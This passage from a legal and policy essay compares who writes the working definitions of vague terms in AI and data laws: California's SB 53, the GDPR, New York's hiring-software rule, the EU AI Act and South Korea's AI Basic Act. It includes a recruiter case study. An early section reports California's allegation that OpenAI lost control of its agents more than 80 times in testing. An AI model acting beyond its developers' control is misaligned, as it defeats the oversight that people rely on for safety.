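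Snow's answer is still the closest thing to an official interpretation of the term. Snow's office receives the reports, but the Attorney General decides whether to sue a company that didn't send one, and a judge would have the final say. In the meantime, a company with a similar incident can cite Snow's answer as a reason not to report it. New York and Illinois have adopted the same definition, so the uncertainty extends to those states.

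The state might not have learned much even from a mandatory report. Arnold and Llerena note that such laws require little more than the incident's date and a short summary.

### What the Attorney General has done

As of early December 2026, California has announced no enforcement action under SB 53, over GPT-5.3-Codex or anything else. Attorney General Rob Bonta has acted on AI in other ways. In February, Reuters reported in *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) that he was setting up an AI accountability programme and investigating sexualised images made by xAI's chatbot. After the Hugging Face hack, his office opened a formal investigation of OpenAI and, at the end of September, served a subpoena, which it announced in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

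On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI. The caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The state accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight, and of losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure the state attributes to OpenAI. According to the complaint, the company answered the state's subpoenas largely with public information and redacted messages. Barmann (2026) reported in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* that OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found.

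The state alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and that its public assurances about monitoring and secure test environments were misleading. These claims are close to the duty in SB 53, but they don't depend on how OpenAI worded its framework, because even a vague promise can mislead people. SB 53 could still play a part in the case, since unfair competition law also covers business practices that break other laws.

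SB 53 gives private groups no right to seek its penalties, but four non-profit organisations also sued under the unfair competition law in November, naming Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. In their joint *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they ask for a court order and rely heavily on what the companies' leaders have said about the dangers of AI.

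### Is it a good idea to let companies write the rule?

The strongest argument for letting companies write their own frameworks is that they know more about their models than any legislator does. A company can name a specific ability in its framework, attach specific safeguards to it and revise the framework as the technology changes. The EU's standards for high-risk AI, by contrast, have been late twice. A framework can also lead a company to take steps that no statute could have specified in advance. In August 2026, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said its forthcoming model Astra had reached a "critical" threshold for cyberattacks and that the company had paused some internal work on the model until it had better security.

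A company can loosen its framework as quickly as it can tighten it. SB 53 allows this if the company publishes any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. A company may not even need to edit the text. OpenAI's February clarification narrowed the safeguard rule in a report on one model, and it is unsettled whether that counts as a material change or only an explanation.

The penalties give companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, since the Attorney General could later use any precise sentence against them. A company's lawyers have good reason to replace "will" with "may" at the next revision. The risk of public embarrassment discourages this, and customers may prefer a developer with firm commitments, but the law does not strengthen either incentive. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, described SB 53's minimum as little more than "a voluntary safety plan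 of your choice" that a company then has to be honest about.

Nobody routinely checks whether companies keep to their plans. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) warned before the law took effect that enforcement would rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) quotes Newsom saying that the bill "does a little, not enough". The Midas Project's allegation began with outsiders comparing two public documents, but outsiders can't do that for safeguards that only employees see. METR and Redwood had unusual access to OpenAI but agreed not to examine how well its safeguards worked, which is what an enforcer would most need to know. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

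*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends the arrangement in which companies design their safety practices and the state verifies them, but says California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be. So far the state has mostly trusted companies and verified very little. It could easily fix the worst of the February problem by requiring companies to publish any new interpretation of a framework before they release the model that benefits from it.

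California may soon go further than SB 53. OpenAI's leaders, who opposed SB 1047, have called for SB 53 to be strengthened. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations by 16 November on mandatory independent verification, auditors inside companies, kill switches and wider incident reporting, according to Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. California's existing audit laws don't require any developer to be audited.

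## Who wrote the working definition in each case

Numbers in brackets are completed months since enactment.

| Law and open term | Enacted | Binds from | First official guidance | First major enforcement step | First ruling by a high court | Author of the working definition | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU machinery law: a driver's view must not endanger anyone | May 2006 | December 2009 | Standard EN 474-1; disputed version cited November 2013 | Restriction of the standard, January 2015 (103) | None | A CEN committee, using an ISO test | No |
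| GDPR: "based solely on automated processing" | April 2016 | May 2018 | October 2017 (17) | Uber case in Amsterdam, March 2021 (58) | December 2023 (91) | Data protection authorities | Yes, and judges extended it |
| GDPR: "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" consent | April 2016 | May 2018 | November 2017 (19) | Google fine, January 2019 (32) | October 2019 (41) | Advertising industry | Largely not |
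| New York City: "substantially assist or replace" | November 2021 | January 2023 | September 2022 (10) | Enforcement begins, July 2023 (19) | None | City department, after employers' comments | Untested |
| EU AI Act: "high-risk" uses | June 2024 | December 2027 | May 2026 (23) | None | None | European Commission, in draft | Untested |
| EU AI Act: "appropriate" accuracy and other product requirements | June 2024 | December 2027 | First cited standard, October 2026 (28) | None | None | JTC 21, with the Commission reviewing | Untested |
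| EU AI Act: "effectively" overseen | June 2024 | December 2027 | Spanish guide, 2025 (6 to 18) | None | None | JTC 21, still drafting | Untested |
| EU AI Act: "adequate" cybersecurity and other duties on general-purpose models | June 2024 | August 2025 | July 2025 (12) | Requests for information, August 2026 (26) | None | Thirteen experts, the Commission and developers | No decision yet |
| California: a developer's plan against catastrophic risk | September 2025 | January 2026 | Testimony at a hearing, August 2026 (10) | None | None | Each developer | Disputed, untested |

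Only three of the nine definitions have been tested with a clear result. The data protection authorities' reading of "solely" survived. The excavator committee's test lost its presumption of conformity, and the advertising industry had to give up parts of its consent framework. Three cases are too few to prove that private authors do worse, and a definition that nobody complains about may never be tested.

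The GDPR's rules on consent and automated decisions were enacted on the same date and enforced by the same authorities, but the Court of Justice ruled on consent 41 months after enactment and on automated decisions after 91. France's CNIL had moved quickly on consent, but the evidence was also easier to get. An inspector can see a pre-ticked box from any computer, while the Amsterdam judges had to rely on Uber to explain what its reviewers in Kraków had done. Evidence about human oversight under the AI Act will also be hard to get, since most of it will be in employers' own records.

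A quick fine did not displace the industry's framework either, and websites had until 90 months after enactment to adopt the corrected version. The easiest correction in any of the cases was for connected devices, where the European Commission restricted the weak clauses six months before the duties applied.

New York's hiring department published a draft definition after ten months and made the final version binding, but has enforced it so little that the definition remains untested. In California, nobody had the power to write a definition, and the first official interpretation of "critical safety incident" came from a witness at a hearing, seven months after the duty to report began.

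### The cost of settling a rule early

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, uses economics to explain when a legislator should leave a term open. For Kaplow, the content of a "rule" is set before people act, while the content of a "standard" is set afterwards by whoever judges the conduct. (Technical standards like EN 474-1 are unrelated.) A rule costs more to write, but a standard costs more to comply with and enforce, because every company pays for advice on what it means and every authority or judge has to work it out again.

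So the number of people who need the answer matters a great deal. Leaving aside what authorities save, a precise rule is the cheaper choice when

N × s > P

where N is the number of companies, s is what each saves on advice, and P is the extra cost of writing the rule. Suppose, with invented figures, that precision costs €4.5 million more and saves each company €10,000. It pays for itself once 450 companies are affected. If the law covers only ten developers, each would have to save €450,000.

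Thousands of employers use hiring software, and both New York and the EU chose to define their terms before enforcing the rules. The EU also postponed enforcement, partly because companies would otherwise have faced much higher costs. California's frontier AI law covers only a few developers and leaves most of the content to them.

The theory is less helpful in explaining what happened to those terms next. New York settled its definition in advance, but the definition depends on how much weight an employer gives a tool, which few employers have measured. It has the form of a rule but is about as hard to apply as a vague standard. Kaplow separates the timing of a rule from its level of detail, but that distinction doesn't help an employer who hasn't measured the weight.

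Kaplow's comparison also assumes that everyone's costs are known, but developers of advanced models know far more than the AI Office about what a safeguard would cost them. This is one reason the office has to keep asking them.

The bigger difficulty is who wrote the definition. IAB Europe produced its consent framework early, and the shared technical format spared thousands of websites from designing their own. Judged only by the websites' costs, it was a success. But much of the burden fell on visitors whose data companies used without valid consent. Kaplow's framework would include that harm, though the people writing the specification had little reason to consider it.

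### When companies' paperwork becomes the legal test

Sociologists of law have studied cases where the regulated organisations write the working definition. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work without specifying how employers should prevent it, and many employers set up internal grievance procedures. *The endogeneity of legal regulation* (Edelman and colleagues, 1999) argues that personnel professionals promoted these procedures as protection against lawsuits, employers adopted them, and judges then came to accept them as a sign of fair treatment. "Endogeneity" means that the content of the law develops inside the organisations it regulates. A compliance measure can therefore become part of the legal test whether or not it reduces discrimination.

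Waldman's *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) extends the argument to privacy law, including the GDPR, drawing on interviews with engineers, privacy professionals and vendors' executives. Vague duties leave compliance staff to decide what the law means in practice, and many treat it more as a risk to the company than as a protection for consumers. The staff produce training sessions, audits and paper trails, which judges and policymakers then mistake for compliance or legislators write into statutes. Waldman argues that clear rules don't necessarily help, because they are often about process, and software can generate a record of a process.

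The Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's own description of its reviews, much as this theory predicts, but the Court of Appeal did not. The Court of Justice did not defer to common practice on pre-ticked boxes either.

European courts have therefore mostly refused to take the last step in Edelman's sequence. One likely reason is that the GDPR makes companies responsible for demonstrating that they comply, so a written procedure is only the start of the inquiry. Another is that the GDPR is ten years old, while American courts took decades to accept grievance procedures.

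Legislators have been more accommodating than judges. California turned developers' voluntary safety plans into legal duties, which is close to the route into statute that Waldman describes. The AI Act's presumption of conformity goes further in one respect, because it commits authorities in advance to accepting a cited standard. The only standard cited so far covers company procedures. If Edelman and Waldman are right, European law is most exposed through this presumption.

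AI literacy fits the theory less well. The Commission itself decided that an internal record of training would be enough, and the EU later weakened the duty in the statute, so companies did not have to invent a symbolic form of compliance and wait for a court to accept it.

Waldman's pessimism also survives some of the industry's defeats in court, since IAB Europe's framework is still in wide use.

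### Meaning made in conversation

Julia Black, a British scholar of regulation, argues in *Regulatory Conversations* (2002) that exchanges among everyone involved in a field of regulation help to create that field. People settle what words mean by using them with each other, and fight over those meanings because language carries power.

*Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2008) examines Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA), which relied on such exchanges. The FSA supervised banks partly through broad principles, which let it act on conduct nobody had foreseen. For example, traders at Citigroup sold €12.9 billion of European government bonds within seconds and bought back €3.8 billion at lower prices. No specific rule prohibited this, but the FSA fined the bank £4 million and made it give up £9.96 million in profit for failing to act with due care and manage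 its risks properly.

Such flexibility creates what Black calls "interpretive risk", the chance that a company reads a principle differently from its regulator. The FSA reduced that risk by confirming guidance that industry bodies had written. It called the confirmed guidance a "shield" and not a "sword". The code of practice for general-purpose models has a similar role, since following it helps a developer and refusing to sign is not itself a breach.

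The case of general-purpose models looks most like Black's account, because of the AI Office's year of dialogues and the taskforce it shares with the code's signatories. The inspectors' informal advice on excavators after 2015 is a smaller example.

A regulator can work out what a rule means in conversation with companies only if it can keep talking to the same ones. The AI Office can do that with thirty developers, but a national authority can't do it with every employer that buys hiring software. The FSA's supervisors had a continuing relationship with banks, which the New York department that oversees hiring software has never had with employers.

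Talking also doesn't guarantee agreement. The advertising industry and Europe's data protection authorities met in workshops and still published conflicting views on consent.

Under California's SB 53, penalties push developers towards vaguer wording because they write the rules themselves. Black argues that if a regulator punishes every mistake, companies will demand precise instructions until the principles turn into a rulebook, but this assumes that somebody else writes the rules.

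Rejected job applicants rarely take part in these conversations. Black treats regulatory talk as a contest of power, so the theory can explain their absence, but it doesn't offer a way to include them.

### One recruiter under four laws

Suppose an employer receives 600 applications. Software ranks them, and a recruiter spends 20 seconds on each. The recruiter has training and full authority to overrule the ranking, but does so only six times. Assume that each law covers the employer and that its rules already apply.

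| Law | What matters | Likely result | What the employer or vendor must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Whether the recruiter really influenced the outcome | Probably a solely automated decision | Find one of the three legal grounds, offer human intervention and explain the logic |
| New York City's rule | How much weight the employer gives the ranking | Covered if the ranking counts most, arguable if the employer's policy gives it less | Get a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates |
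| California's privacy rules | Whether the recruiter analysed the ranking and other relevant information | Probably no human involvement | Give notice and explanations, and allow opt-outs with some exceptions for hiring |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Whether the software allows effective oversight | High-risk whatever the recruiter does | The vendor must design for oversight; the employer must assign and support competent people |

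Under the GDPR, the six overrulings are the employer's best evidence, but they mostly help with those six applicants. For each of the other 594, a court that followed the Amsterdam Court of Appeal would want to know what the recruiter had considered. The ranking software's vendor has a problem too, because a customer who follows a score 99% of the time draws "strongly" on it, as SCHUFA's customers did. The employer could still argue that it needed software to produce a shortlist, but that argument is much weaker with 600 applications than with tens of thousands.

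The recruiter's speed is almost irrelevant in New York. If the employer's policy weights the ranking at 30% of the total and the recruiter's rating at 70%, the employer can argue that the law does not apply, even if the recruiter simply copies the ranking into the rating. An inspector could reply that the ranking decides everything in practice. Nobody has tested that argument, and even if it succeeded, the employer would have to get an audit and give some notices, but would not have to give the recruiter more time.

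California's rules address the recruiter's work most directly. Analysing a score and an application in 20 seconds seems implausible, but the regulations set no minimum time, so an employer might claim that an experienced recruiter can do it.

Article 14 mainly concerns the product. The vendor can point to an override button and a warning about automation bias, but it also had to allow for foreseeable misuse, and misuse by a hurried recruiter is very foreseeable. The employer is exposed through its Article 26 duty to provide "necessary support", which a target of 20 seconds per applicant would hardly satisfy.

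Reviewing each applicant for five minutes would take 50 hours. The review would greatly strengthen the employer's position under the GDPR and in California if the recruiter used the time to look beyond the ranking. It would not by itself change the answer in New York or move the software out of the EU's high-risk category.

A quicker plan would be to spend five minutes on each of the 60 applicants nearest the cut-off and 20 seconds on each of the others, for a total of eight hours. It would probably catch more mistakes per hour of work, but the other 540 applicants could still reasonably claim that software alone had decided their cases.

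From December 2027, records kept under one law may also become evidence under another. If the logs that EU employers must keep show the ranking, the recruiter's choice and the time between them, a rejected applicant could use them in a GDPR claim. An international employer that told New York its ranking carried little weight would find it hard to explain why its recruiters agreed with the ranking 99% of the time.

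### South Korea's deliberate window

Most of the delays in the nine cases came from staggered dates, slow drafting or overstretched authorities, but South Korea suspended enforcement on purpose. Its parliament passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026. Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* describes the time between as a preparation period of nearly 13 months. Companies now have to comply, but the Ministry of Science and ICT has put off most fines and fact-finding investigations for at least a year.

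The ministry makes exceptions for serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations, according to the International Trade Administration, a US government agency that advises exporters. The law firm Shin & Kim reports that the suspension also covers corrective orders. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes ministry documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium".

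During the suspension, guidelines supply most of the working definition, because the Act "offers scant detail" on what companies must do, according to ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*. The five sets of guidelines cover how to decide which AI is "high-impact", operators' duties, impact assessments, transparency for generative AI, and the safety of advanced AI. Bae, Kim & Lee's *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025) shows that law firms were already analysing the high-impact guidelines in October 2025. The ministry released a version on the day the law took effect and revised it a week later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT released revised high-impact AI decision guidelines*. Chambers' *Recent Regulatory Trends in AI Industry* reports that the ministry also planned a task force, starting in February 2026, to review both the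 Act and the guidelines, and said it would collect feedback during the suspension.

Companies must ensure human oversight of high-impact AI in fields such as nuclear safety, drinking water, transport and healthcare, according to Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* (2026). The guideline on operators' duties, *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*, has a separate section of about six pages on human "management and supervision" of such systems, less than half the space it gives to risk management. It also has a self-assessment checklist, a template for the documents companies must keep, and a worked example for hiring. The employer in the recruiter example would find that more immediately useful than Article 14, for which the European Commission has yet to publish guidelines.

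The arrangement lets the ministry find out what compliance costs before it punishes anyone, and correct its guidelines while mistakes are still easy to fix. But it will hear mostly from companies. The ministry runs its help desk for the Act through the Korea Software Industry Association, and a company that followed the desk's advice in 2026 would have a strong complaint if the ministry fined it for doing so in 2027.

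The exceptions also protect people less than they appear to. A hiring tool that systematically rejected disabled applicants might well violate their rights, but without routine investigations the ministry would depend on somebody else to discover it. The first real test of the Korean guidelines could easily come after a fatal accident, when officials would be under pressure to fault the company and perhaps their own text. The ministry can resume ordinary enforcement on 22 January 2027 at the earliest, and it has kept the option of waiting longer.
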